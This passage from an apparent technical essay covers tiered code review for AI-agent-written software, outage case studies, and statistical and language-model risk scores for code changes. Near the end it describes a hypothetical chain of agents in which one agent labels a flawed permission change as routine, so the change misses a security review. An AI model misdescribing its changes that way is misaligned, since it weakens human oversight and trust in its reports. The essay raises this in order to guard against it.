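Google's security engineers report that a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year. These flaws let an attacker's script run in another user's browser. By 2024, the yearly count across all applications built on the safe frameworks was in the low single digits. These are Google's own figures, and much else changed in ten years, but more diligent review seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

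The method rules out only faults that somebody has defined. The hotel-bill query contained no text from a customer, so a safe query module would have accepted it. Older code may also need exemptions, and each exemption leaves a gap in the protection and needs an owner.

The compiler for the programming language Rust enforces this kind of boundary. It checks most code for memory errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list, and requires programmers to put operations it cannot check inside a block marked `unsafe`. In Kern's example, a list stores its own length. Its lookup function compares the requested position with the length, and only then reads the memory directly in an `unsafe` block. A reviewer can see the check right above the dangerous line. A trigger script can search changes for the word `unsafe`, and a team can set `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` to make the compiler reject such blocks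 in code that should not need them.

But reading only the marked blocks isn't enough. The lookup is safe only if the stored length is correct, and any function in the same module can change that length without using `unsafe`. Changing one digit could therefore make the block dangerous without setting off a trigger, so the whole module belongs in the higher tier. Rust's guarantee also doesn't cover crashes. A program that crashes when it meets an unexpected value is still safe in Rust's sense, but the crash may harm customers.

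### Flags and staged releases as limits in time

Some limits, such as staged rollouts and feature flags, slow the spread of a fault. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. A team can merge code with its flag off, turn it on for its own staff, and turn it off again within minutes if something goes wrong.

Staged release depends on the fault appearing early. Suppose an online shop sends a new product page to 200 visitors and watches for errors. If the page fails for one visitor in twenty, about ten will hit the fault and somebody will notice. If it fails for one in a thousand, the chance that any of the 200 will hit it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Staged release is therefore a good reason to review layout changes lightly, but not changes that touch private data, where a leak may show no symptoms.

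A flag controls only the code inside it. If the same change upgrades an outside library or alters a database table, that part takes effect whether the flag is on or off. People can also set flags incorrectly. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) reports that a configuration change on 19 May 2025 mistakenly disabled a feature flag in Compute Engine, which runs customers' virtual machines, and the disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Flipping a flag should get at least the same tier of review as the code it controls.

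### Separation as a condition in safety standards

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices also lack the resources to check all their software to the highest standard. Their rules allow lighter treatment for less critical parts, but only after the maker has shown that those parts cannot interfere with the critical ones.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. If components with different grades share a system, the maker must develop all of them to the highest grade present unless it demonstrates "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard describes three ways a failure could spread. In a dashboard computer that displays both song titles and the brake warning light, for example, the music code could overwrite the memory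 that the warning uses, occupy the processor so long that the warning comes late, or send the warning code a corrupted message.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, with 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. Components on the same computer can have different levels only if partitioning keeps them apart, and the partitioning software must meet the level of the most critical component it protects. The equivalent in the bookkeeping service is to put the expenses service in tier 4, along with the settings that stop pages from reaching the database directly.

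IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes by the injury it could contribute to. Each part inherits the class of the whole system unless the maker documents why a lower class is justified, including how the part is segregated from the rest. One accepted way to segregate a part is to run it on a separate processor.

These safety standards grade components, while a tier table grades changes, so they don't transfer directly, but their default is worth copying. Code stays in the top class until somebody shows what isolates it, whereas most tier tables list the dangerous folders and leave everything else in a low or middle tier. A typical web company that applied this default everywhere would find most of its code in tier 4 and would soon give up. It could instead apply the rule only to code that holds a password or key to sensitive data, which is less code and easier to check.

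### Leaf code and enforced layers

Teams that rely heavily on AI agents have begun to decide which code to leave unread based on where it sits in the system. In the 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod*, Anthropic researcher Erik Schluntz recommends letting agents work unsupervised mainly on what he calls leaf nodes, the parts of the system that nothing else depends on. His example is a 22,000-line change, much of it written by Anthropic's model Claude, that his team merged into its code for training AI models with reinforcement learning.

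The team spent days on the requirements and on guiding the model. Most of the change was in leaf code that the team did not expect to alter soon, and people reviewed the parts that others would build on. The team ran long stress tests for stability and designed the system so that a person could check its inputs and outputs without reading the code in between. Schluntz says the team ended up as confident in this change as in any other, but he reports only that confidence and gives no figures on later faults.

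Schluntz's argument for leaf code is about maintenance. Badly organised code does limited damage if nobody builds on it. Leaf code can still be a security risk, because security depends on what the code can reach, and a leaf is defined only by what depends on it. Nothing depends on the report page in the first design, but one line in it could expose every customer's data. When an audience member asked about security, Schluntz answered that the system in his example was fully offline. That was a second boundary, and without it, he would have had a much weaker case for leaving the code unread.

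Schluntz also hopes for products that come with login and payments already built, so that people use AI-written code only for the visible part. Such products would sell the second design of the report page as a service.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a more radical case at OpenAI. A team of three engineers, later seven, started from an empty codebase in August 2025 and used the company's coding agent, Codex, to write an internal product. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, none written by hand, and some 1,500 merged pull requests. Human review is optional, and agents do nearly all the reviewing.

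The team controls the structure of the code instead. It divides each business area into six layers, from the definitions of data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as login and feature flags, come in through a single interface. Custom linters (programs that check code against rules) and structural tests reject code that breaks this structure. The agent reads the linters' error messages, which include instructions for fixing the problem. Lopopolo says companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but a team of agents needs it early.

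These rules probably do keep a codebase from becoming tangled, which makes the rest of tiering easier. They are weaker as safety boundaries because a linter only checks the program's text before it runs. It can stop the user interface from importing the database module, but if both run in the same process with the same password, nothing stops the interface code from reaching the database some other way, whether through a workaround or a mistake. Codex also wrote the linters and the configuration for the automated checks, and those files need a human owner for the same reason the tier rules do.

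The setting was also forgiving, with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers. Lopopolo writes that light merge rules would be irresponsible where agents produce less, and that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase stays over years. He cautions against assuming that the results will carry over to other teams without similar investment. The post includes no incident count.

### Two outages that crossed a boundary

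Two companies with extensive isolation and staged releases lost much of their service in 2025 because one kind of change could bypass both safeguards.

Ventrata's status page *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full Google's report on its outage of 12 June 2025, which disrupted Ventrata's checkout. Requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, a program that checks that each request has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May, engineers added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. Nothing went wrong during the release because the new code ran only for a particular kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. The code had no feature flag, and it did not handle missing values.

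Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies this data to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40. In one large region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The failure did not cross into customers' existing infrastructure and streaming resources, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), which preserves Google's updates from the day.

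Staging the release was sound, but Google tested the code without the data that would trigger the fault. The danger came when that data arrived, and the data was not released in stages. CrowdStrike had made the same distinction between code and content a year earlier.

The Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 involved a longer chain of events. Cloudflare's network relays traffic to a large share of the world's websites through a program called the core proxy. One of the proxy's modules, Bot Management, estimates whether a visitor is a person or a machine. The traits it uses for this estimate, called "features", are listed in a file that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes.

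Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05, intended to improve security. The change let users see details of some underlying tables as well as the main ones. The query that built the feature file requested a table's columns without specifying a database, so it began returning duplicates. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200, which was the module's limit. The module's Rust code was written as if this error could not occur, so the module stopped and took the proxy down with it.

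The fault then spread to products unrelated to bots. Workers KV, a storage service that relied on the proxy, failed, as did Access, which handles logins for other companies' staff. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. On an older version of the proxy, the module did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned real people away. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

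The database change was going out gradually, which made the problem harder to diagnose. Good and bad files alternated depending on which part of the database had produced them, and the network kept recovering and failing again. For a time, engineers suspected an attack.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two points where the damage could have stopped. The module could have used safe default values when it could not read the file, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed. The company also admits to a wider gap in how it released changes. Software went out in stages, with automatic reversal, but configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds. On 5 December, a change to a security tool spread the same way and caused a second outage, which disrupted 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

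A closer reading of the triggering change probably would not have prevented the November outage. The permission change was reasonable, and to foresee the failure a reviewer would have needed to know about a careless query in another team's code and a size limit in a third place. A reviewer of the proxy code had a better chance, because the line that assumed success was visible there. The permission change and the proxy code both belong in the top review tier, but most of the people involved did not know the two were linked until the network failed.

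Both companies promised to let traffic through when a check breaks, or "fail open". This is right for a quota check or a bot score, because a few hours of excess use does less harm than a global outage. A permission check must instead refuse access when it breaks. If the expenses service cannot identify the user, it should show an error page rather than risk showing another person's bills. When a team adds a boundary, it should document whether the boundary allows or refuses requests on failure, because a later agent asked to "make this more reliable" may well reverse that choice.

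### Adding boundaries to an existing system

Cloudflare's repairs give some idea of how much work it takes to add such limits late. The company put the work above all other priorities and reported in May 2026 that it had taken a little over two quarters. It built a new tool, Snapstone, that bundles configuration changes and releases them in stages. Teams could do this before, but each had to set it up separately, and few did so consistently. If a program now receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a faulty release first reaches a small share of free customers.

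Cloudflare also wrote its lessons into a rulebook. AI reviewers check every change against it, and a possible violation leads to extra manual review. One rule allows the Rust shortcut behind the November crash only in tests and build scripts. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both outages. That is plausible, but the claim is easy to make because the rules were written with those outages in mind.

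A smaller company can start with the database passwords. Suppose the bookkeeping service has thirty pages that query the database directly, and moving each one behind the expenses service takes two days. One engineer would need sixty working days, or about three months. Agents can write much of the code, but each change alters how the system reaches customers' data, so each needs top-tier review until the move is complete. The benefit also comes late, because a mistake in any page that still has the old password can expose every customer's data.

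Before deciding where boundaries should go, the team needs to know which parts of the software already affect one another. Tools can draw a dependency graph from the source code, showing which files use which others. The team can trace the graph backwards from the login code to find everything that calls it, and forwards to find what it relies on, such as a logging library. The graph also identifies real leaf code, which no other code uses, but it misses connections that run through data. In Cloudflare's case, the proxy code contained no reference to the database whose permissions changed. A generated file linked the two.

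The project's history can reveal some of these links. If two files often change together, they probably depend on each other, whether or not the code says so. The usual measure is confidence, the share of changes to file A that also touched file B:

confidence(A → B) = changes touching both A and B ÷ changes touching A

Suppose the service's developers changed the tax rules 40 times last year, and 30 of those changes also touched the invoice template. The confidence is 75%, far more than chance would produce if the template appears in only 10% of all changes. In the other direction the confidence is only 10%, because the template changed 300 times and 30 of those changes touched the tax rules. Anyone who edits the tax rules should therefore check the template, but most template edits have no bearing on tax. If the table puts the rules in tier 4 and the template in tier 2, the team should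 find out why they change together. The template may do some of the tax arithmetic, in which case that part should move into the tax code.

Agents distort this measure. An agent that renames something throughout the codebase makes hundreds of files look connected, so the team should leave out very large changes. An agent that splits one task into ten small pull requests hides real connections, so the team should count all the changes for one task as a single change. Change history also doesn't show connections between pieces of code that nobody has had to change together. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, for example, was far above normal use, so people had little reason to edit it along with the query.

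The team can find dependencies that the system diagram doesn't show by breaking things on purpose in a test copy of the system. It turns off one service at a time, or feeds it an empty file or one twice the usual size, and records what else stops working. If the login page fails when the bot detector is off, the login page depends on it, and changes to the bot detector belong in the login page's tier until someone separates the two.

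## Scoring the risk of each change with statistical and language models

A tier table based on file locations assigns every change to a file the same tier. Under the online shop's table, a corrected comment in the payment code needs the same two specialists as a new way of calculating the charge, although comments almost never affect how a program runs. In a lower tier, a new font on the product page and a rewrite of the search ranking both get one reader.

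A script can deal with the comment by stripping all comments from the old and new versions and checking that the rest is identical. Picking out the riskier changes to the search page is much harder to script. A risk score is meant to do this by estimating, from the record of past changes and incidents, how likely a new change is to cause an incident. The tier table ranks changes mainly by the harm they could do, so a score adds probability, which the table mostly leaves out.

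Meta built a model called the Diff Risk Score to loosen code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when engineers may not merge changes because an outage would be especially costly. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods Meta used before the model. At first, release engineers decided which changes could go ahead, but Meta grew too large for that. Experts then listed risky folders, and Meta blocked only the changes that touched them. The lists relied on the experts' impressions, needed constant updating, and blocked every change to a listed folder, even edits to comments. Meta replaced them with the Diff Risk Score.

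### How the Diff Risk Score works

Training the model requires examples of changes that caused harm. Meta formally records an incident when a product's core function fails with no workaround, when many customers report the same critical problem, or when there is an important privacy, security, pricing or billing problem. Engineers then investigate to identify the trigger, which is often a change but can also be a hardware or network failure. Each past change is labelled 1 if it triggered an incident and 0 if it didn't. Most researchers have no such records, so they infer which change caused a problem from the later repair, for example by finding the change that last edited the lines the repair altered. This wrongly identifies many changes as causes.

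Next come the features, the measurable facts from which the model makes its prediction. The standard ones in this field cover a change's size, how widely it spreads across files, the history of those files and the developer's experience, according to *KG-Commit* (2026). Meta calculated nearly 100 and kept about a dozen, preferring those that developers could understand and act on. The version that Abreu and colleagues describe used:

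- **the change:** lines added and deleted relative to the size of the file, the number of files, and whether it creates new ones
- **the files:** their complexity and programming language, how many people have edited them, whether they or their folder had a part in an earlier incident, and whether they belong to a critical service
- **the author:** whether they created the file, and how many changes they have merged before

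Meta calculates each feature using its value when the change merged. Otherwise, a feature such as "an earlier incident in this file" might include the incident the model is supposed to predict.

A logistic regression combines the features into a probability:

probability of an incident = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature and each w is its weight. Training finds the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. Each feature multiplies the odds of an incident by some amount. For illustration, suppose an ordinary change has odds of 1 in 1,000. If an earlier incident in the same file triples the odds, a critical service doubles them, and an inexperienced author multiplies them by 1.5, a change with all three features has odds of 9 in 1,000.

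The odds would be about the same if the same author corrected a comment in that file, because none of these features describes what the new lines do. A regression is therefore still somewhat coarse, like the folder lists. It can also miss a pattern of code that has repeatedly caused incidents in other files.

Abreu and colleagues therefore tried language models, which take the text of the change as input. Their best one started from the version of Code Llama, Meta's openly available programming model, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Meta trained it further on its own code and past changes, then fine-tuned it to predict incidents. For each past change, the model received the title, the author's test plan and the changed lines, followed by the label. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and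 fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct label. To score a new change, Meta leaves the label off and uses the probability that the next token is "1" as the score.

The model's output is useful for ranking changes, but it shouldn't be read as the actual probability of an incident. Only 0.23% of the changes in the training data had caused incidents, so a model trained on that data could be right almost every time by predicting that no change would cause one. The researchers therefore removed most of the harmless examples until there were five for each harmful one. Incidents are far more common in the reduced data than in practice, which probably inflates the raw probabilities. Meta expresses its current score as a percentile, which depends only on how changes rank against each other.

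Abreu and colleagues expected that a chatbot asked to rate each change out of ten, though simpler to use, would give inconsistent ratings from one change to the next. They also found that fine-tuning on incidents was essential, because without it both of the Code Llama models they tried did worse than the regression. Training on past changes helped too, since the 13-billion-parameter model beat a 34-billion-parameter model that was trained on code but not on the history of its changes. But fine-tuning took two to four hours on 64 specialised processors, while a regression trains in minutes on ordinary ones.

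### What the score would have caught in 2023

The researchers backtested the models, meaning they applied them to past changes whose outcomes were already known. They trained the models on 855,282 changes from one organisation within Meta, made from January 2022 to early May 2023, and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to the start of October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. Splitting the data by date matters because a model in real use can be trained only on past changes.

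Recall at a flagged share is the percentage of incident-causing changes that fall within the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of test changes, as ranked by a model's scores. Flagging changes at random would catch 5%, 10% and 50% of them on average. The table shows the models' recall, including at a second organisation whose changes the language model had not trained on.

| Share of changes flagged | Regression | Best language model | Regression, second organisation | Same language model, second organisation |
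|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.9 | 21.9 |
| 10% | 27.9 | 42.3 | 26.3 | 39.4 |
| 50% | 84.6 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 88.8 |

In the first organisation, the language model caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as the regression. Its advantage almost disappears when 50% of changes are flagged because the regression already catches most incidents at that level. The result from the second organisation is encouraging because it suggests that the model learned something about risky changes in general, though the numbers are small, with 35 incidents compared with 19 when 5% of changes are flagged.

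Even at the most cautious setting, the half of the changes with lower risk scores contained 35 of the 305 that caused incidents. The score tends to rank incident-causing changes as riskier, but a low score doesn't mean that a change is harmless.

These models are now three years old, and Meta has since moved to larger ones. In August 2025, Meta reported that during a sensitive period in 2024 its engineers had merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it gave no incident count. By 2026, about 20 of Meta's tools used the score, including some that recommend reviewers for high-scored changes and others that help decide which changes may merge without a human reviewer.

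### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Adams and colleagues say that Meta optimises the current score to catch as many incidents as possible for a given share of diffs flagged, "for example, flagging 10% of diffs while catching 60%" of incident-causing changes. This is an illustration, not a measured result, so the 42.3% from the 2023 data is still the best published measurement for Meta when 10% of diffs are flagged. The illustration is useful for working out what a good score would achieve.

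Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, of which 20 will cause incidents.

| | Changes | Incident-causing changes | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 0.09% |

An unflagged change is 13.5 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, but unflagged changes still cause 8 of the 20 incidents, or 40%, because there are nine times as many of them. A company can use the difference in likelihood to decide where an hour of reading does the most good, and the 40% share to judge what it risks by not reading unflagged changes.

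The flagged changes have a different problem. Only 12 of the 1,000 cause an incident, so the score's precision, the share of flagged changes that are really harmful, is 1.2%. It follows from three numbers:

precision = recall × incident rate ÷ share flagged = 0.6 × 0.002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.012

Even a perfect model would have a precision of only 2%, because just 20 of the 1,000 flagged changes would be ones that cause incidents. Flagging fewer changes could raise precision, but an imperfect model would then miss more incidents. With 10% of changes flagged in Meta's backtest, the best language model caught about 129 incident-causing changes among roughly 18,100 flagged, a precision of 0.7%.

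At a precision of 1.2%, a reviewer reads about 83 flagged changes for each one that will cause an incident, and it is hard to stay suspicious after the first few dozen harmless ones. A flag is therefore a poor reason to block a change, but a reasonable one to ask a second person to read it or to release it more slowly.

Rarity also makes published results hard to compare, because researchers often test their models on data with a far higher share of faulty changes than real codebases have. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) measured how much difference this makes for models that predict which changes introduce security flaws. The usual test data for the Linux kernel had roughly as many flawed changes as safe ones, while realistic data had 127 safe changes for every flawed one.

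The study used PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Across Linux and the video software FFmpeg, leading models' results fell by between 89% and 98%. The best model on realistic Linux data scored 0.031. A random ranking would score about 0.008, so the model did better than chance but was far from good enough to rely on.

### Studies at Prime Video, on Apache projects and of risky lines

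Three later studies address problems that Meta's backtest did not solve. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to score changes at Amazon's Prime Video without using any information about who wrote them. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) presents a free tool for teams that lack Meta's resources. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to show Meta's engineers which lines make a change risky.

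| Study | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurup and colleagues | 2,980 changes at Prime Video, 149 of which caused incidents | Precision and recall | Precision 92.6%, recall 78.8% |
| Sayedsalehi and colleagues | 106,674 changes to 14 Apache open-source projects, 28,239 of which introduced a bug | Recall at a flagged share | 31.5% at 5% flagged, 50.3% at 10%, 86.4% at 30% |
| Liu and colleagues | Changes that caused outages at Meta, with the responsible lines marked by experts | Share of changes where the highlighting includes a responsible line | 53.85% when highlighting two blocks, about 26% of the changed lines |

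Prime Video freezes its code around live sport, as Meta did around Black Friday. To predict the risk of each change there, Kurup and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They gave it 28 features of the changed code and its files, such as how deeply conditions are nested. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 calculated many of these features. The researchers left out code authors' records to protect privacy, and file histories because new services have none.

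The size of a change added almost nothing to the prediction. In the study, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.846 with all the features and 0.848 without the measures of size. A version using only the structure of the code scored 0.809, and one using only size scored 0.565.

The precision of 92.6% looks hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, partly because one in twenty changes in this dataset caused an incident, compared with about two in a thousand at Meta. With the same error rates on 10,000 changes at Meta, the model would catch about 16 of the 20 that caused incidents and raise about 33 false alarms, a precision of around 32%. That would still be very good, and there are reasons to doubt that the model would achieve it.

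The researchers cross-validated the model by dividing the data into ten random parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other nine. The model could therefore learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting. The paper mentions 100 code reviews but 149 risky commits, so some reviews probably contributed several commits. A random division could put one of these in the training data and a nearly identical one in the test data. A logistic regression on the same data had a precision of only 11.6% and a recall of 19.9%, surprisingly far below the model's results. Kurup and colleagues say they still have to test the model on later changes and plan to run it silently during live events.

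They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change, its features and a few labelled examples, and asked it to rate the risk directly. It found 77.9% of the risky changes, but only 15.7% of the changes it flagged were risky. It did better than its predecessor, and current models may do better still. For now, the result supports the view at Meta that a general-purpose model needs training on past incidents before its ratings are very useful.

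DRS-OSS is a complete tool whose model reads the commit message and the change along with the standard features. A team can install it on GitHub, where it posts a verdict and a confidence level on each pull request. Its evaluation split the data by date, as Meta's did, but it predicts bugs rather than incidents, and most bugs never bring a service down. Sayedsalehi and colleagues acknowledge that the original training data for Llama 3.1, the underlying model, may also have included Apache code.

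The reported figures also cannot all describe the same test data. The tool's precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 19% of the test changes were faulty. In that case the riskiest 5% could contain at most 26% of the faulty changes, but the paper reports 31.5%.

A small company that wants to train such a model on its own incidents will find that it has too few. Meta's training data contained 1,981 incident-causing changes. A company that merges 3,000 changes a year and has Meta's incident rate would record about six a year, and would need some 330 years to collect as many. It can use a model trained elsewhere, or it can write a formula by hand. *Assay* (2026) scores each module of a program like this:

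risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that depend on it ÷ 10)

A module with 12 recent commits and 8 modules that depend on it gets a risk score of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The formula is based on the reasonable ideas that frequently changed code is unstable and that mistakes in widely used code do more damage. The paper claims only that the score is explicit, takes little compute, and rises with the risk factors, not that it predicts incidents.

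Engineers complained that they didn't know why the score had flagged their changes. In a regression, the weights partly explain the score. For language models, Liu and colleagues used attention weights, which are numbers calculated inside the model that indicate how strongly each part of the input influenced the next step. They added up these weights for each block of neighbouring changed lines and highlighted the blocks with the highest totals.

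A single highlighted block included a responsible line in 30.76% of cases, and a pair of highlighted blocks did in 53.85%. An engineer who read only the two highlighted blocks would miss the cause nearly half the time. The paper doesn't give the number of changes tested, but nearly all its percentages are multiples of one twenty-sixth, so there may have been only 26. It also compares the highlighting only with no highlighting, so marking the two largest blocks might have worked just as well.

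Of 55 pieces of feedback from engineers who tried the tool, 48 were negative, though annoyed people are more likely to respond. The engineers complained that it highlighted test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. A more basic problem is that attention doesn't show whether a block of code raised or lowered the change's score, so a highlighted block may have lowered it.

### What the scores miss

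A risk model can learn only from incidents that somebody noticed. Meta's definition of an incident includes serious security and privacy problems, but a change that introduced an undiscovered permission error is labeled 0, like any harmless change. Because people notice crashes far sooner than leaks, the model will learn much more about crashes. Adding known security flaws to the training data might help, but the results on Linux suggest that such flaws are hard to predict even for models trained to find them.

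The label also doesn't record how bad the incident was. A ten-minute failure of the search page and the theft of every customer's address both count as 1. This is one reason a score cannot replace the tier table. A two-line edit to the login check could easily get a low score because it is small and touches a single file, especially if that file has no history of incidents.

Labels also take time to arrive. The Google Cloud code that failed in June 2025 had been in place for two weeks before any data triggered it, so the training data for a model trained in the first week of June would have labeled the change safe. Waiting a few months before using a change for training makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves the newest code and tools out of the training data. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse over time and need regular retraining.

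AI agents make this worse because they undermine the features that describe the author. If an agent merges changes under its own account, it may soon have merged thousands, and the regression will treat it as the most experienced developer in the company. If it works under a developer's name, the regression uses that person's experience to score the change, although they may not have read it. Features of the code itself still apply when an AI wrote it, as Kurup and colleagues point out, but the same feature may indicate a different amount of risk, and they did not test agent-written changes separately.

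Percentiles can hide a general rise in risk because they only rank changes against each other. If agents doubled the incident rate of every kind of change, the ranking and the recall at each flagged share would stay the same, but unflagged changes would cause twice as many incidents. A team that uses percentiles also needs to track the number of incidents.

Acting on the score can also make it less reliable. Meta has people review changes before they merge, so its records mostly show the faults that reviewers missed. A class of changes may have a clean record because it is harmless or because reviewers have been removing its faults, and a backtest cannot distinguish the two cases. If the team stops reviewing that class, its record will stay clean only if the changes were harmless. Extra scrutiny of high-scored changes, meanwhile, prevents some of their incidents, so a model retrained on the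 new records may wrongly rate such changes as safe.

Some incidents are caused by changes that a risk score for code does not assess. Meta says that code changes cause more of its incidents than any other category, but that configuration changes are another large category. It has begun to build separate models for configuration changes, and describes this work as less mature. The CrowdStrike failure and both Cloudflare outages began with changes to content, permissions or configuration, so even an excellent score for code might not have flagged them.

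### Guarding against a wrong score

Most of these problems do little harm if the score can raise a change's tier but never lower it. The login check then stays in tier 4 whatever its score, while a product-page change with a score in the top tenth moves from tier 2 to tier 3. The team gives up some savings, because comment edits in the payment code still go to specialists unless a separate check lets them through. Meta's automated reviewer relies more on the score, but it also excludes some code regardless of score, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley controls on financial reporting. It also uses a language model to look for specific dangers, such as exposed passwords or a way around the login.

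Combining methods can help fill gaps in the features. Abreu and colleagues added the language model's score to the regression as a feature, so the result reflects both the content of the change and the history of the files.

For changes written by agents, Meta uses the track record of the agent's instructions in place of the author's experience. Its agent RACER works from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. Before a runbook's changes can merge without human review, the runbook must go 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes. Adams and colleagues do not state this minimum, but it matters because a small number of clean changes is weak evidence of safety. When *n* changes have caused no incidents, statisticians put the highest plausible incident rate at about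 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 clean changes, the true rate could still be 3%, or fifteen times Meta's average. Showing that a runbook is probably no worse than average takes about 1,500 clean changes.

A wrong risk score does the most damage when nobody notices it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in a chain of AI agents. One agent describes a flawed change to the permission rules as a routine adjustment of business logic. The next agent relies on that description and assigns a general programmer to review it instead of a security specialist, who might have noticed the flaw. The paper proposes a design and has no data on how often such mistakes occur, but the mechanism is plausible. A risk model that takes a change's title and test plan as input could be misled in the same way.

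Kamalı and colleagues suggest that the agent that assesses risk should report low confidence when a file has little history. The online shop could move low-confidence changes up a tier, since a new file has not yet had time to cause incidents. To check how it sorts changes, the shop can also have a security engineer look at, say, twenty low-scored changes each week and choose a tier for each before seeing the one it was given. This is much quicker than a full code review, because the engineer only has to recognise that a change affects permissions or money, not find a fault in it. If the engineer chooses a higher tier, the change gets a proper review at once, even if it has already merged, and the team looks for a trigger that would have put it in that tier.

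## Dividing reviewer hours among the tiers

After assigning a change to a tier, the team still has to decide how long to spend reviewing it. Close review of a login change could take anywhere from twenty minutes to most of a day, which leaves less time for other work, such as reviewing a payment change. One way to decide is to treat total reviewer hours as fixed and find the division among tiers that minimizes expected damage.

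### The value of one more hour

Let p be the probability that a change contains a serious fault, which a risk score or past incidents can roughly supply, and let L be the loss if the fault reaches production. Without review, the expected loss from the change is pL. Suppose that t hours of reading find the fault with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how productive the reading is. If k is 1 per hour, the first hour finds 63% of faults, the second finds 63% of those that remain, and so on. The expected loss after review is then

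pL × e^(−kt)

and the team wants the smallest total across all changes for a fixed number of hours.

After t hours on a change, further reading reduces its expected loss at a rate of kpL × e^(−kt) per hour. If that rate is higher for one change than for another, moving a minute to the first from the second lowers the total. In the best division, therefore, the rate is the same for every change that anyone reads. Call this common rate λ (lambda), the value of one more hour of review. Setting the rate equal to λ and solving for t gives

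t = (1/k) × ln(kpL ÷ λ)

A change whose kpL is below λ gets no review time, because even its first minute of review would save less than the same minute spent on another change. The team finds λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the reading times add up to the hours available.

This rule comes from Bernard Koopman, who worked in a US Navy research group on anti-submarine warfare during the Second World War, according to *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986). He wanted to divide a limited search between areas of sea, each with a known chance of containing the target. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives his answer step by step. A searcher on a random path keeps crossing water already searched, so the chance of detection follows an exponential curve that approaches certainty without reaching it. Areas whose chance of containing the target is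 below a threshold get no search. In code review, the areas are code changes, and expected loss takes the place of the chance of containing the target.

Koopman also noticed that if a search fails and more hours become available, dividing the new hours in the best way gives each place the same total as planning for all the hours from the start. A review team can therefore begin before it knows how many hours it will have that week, as long as it gives each new half-hour to the change where reading currently saves the most.

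*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an earlier method by Aman that also uses a budget. A program picks the set of files most likely to contain bugs while keeping total review effort within a fixed limit. The method selects which files to review but doesn't determine how long to spend on each.

### A hundred hours for 500 changes

Suppose a company has 500 changes to merge and 100 hours of reviewers' time, and k is 1 per hour. Twenty changes have an expected loss of $1,000 each, eighty have $100 and four hundred have $5, which makes $30,000 in all. If reviewers read only the first two groups, their times must satisfy

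20 × ln(1,000 ÷ λ) + 80 × ln(100 ÷ λ) = 100

which gives λ ≈ $58.30 an hour. The $5 changes are far below that, so leaving them unread was correct. The table compares this division with two simpler ones.

| Division of the 100 hours | Each $1,000 change | Each $100 change | Each $5 change | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 12 min | 12 min | 12 min | $24,560 |
| In proportion to expected loss | 3 h 20 min | 20 min | 1 min | $8,410 |
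| By the formula | 2 h 51 min | 32 min | none | $7,830 |

The formula leaves $58.30 of expected loss in each of the hundred changes that people read, or $5,830 in total. The unread changes add $2,000. A change with ten times the expected loss of another always gets 2.3 more hours of review, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3.

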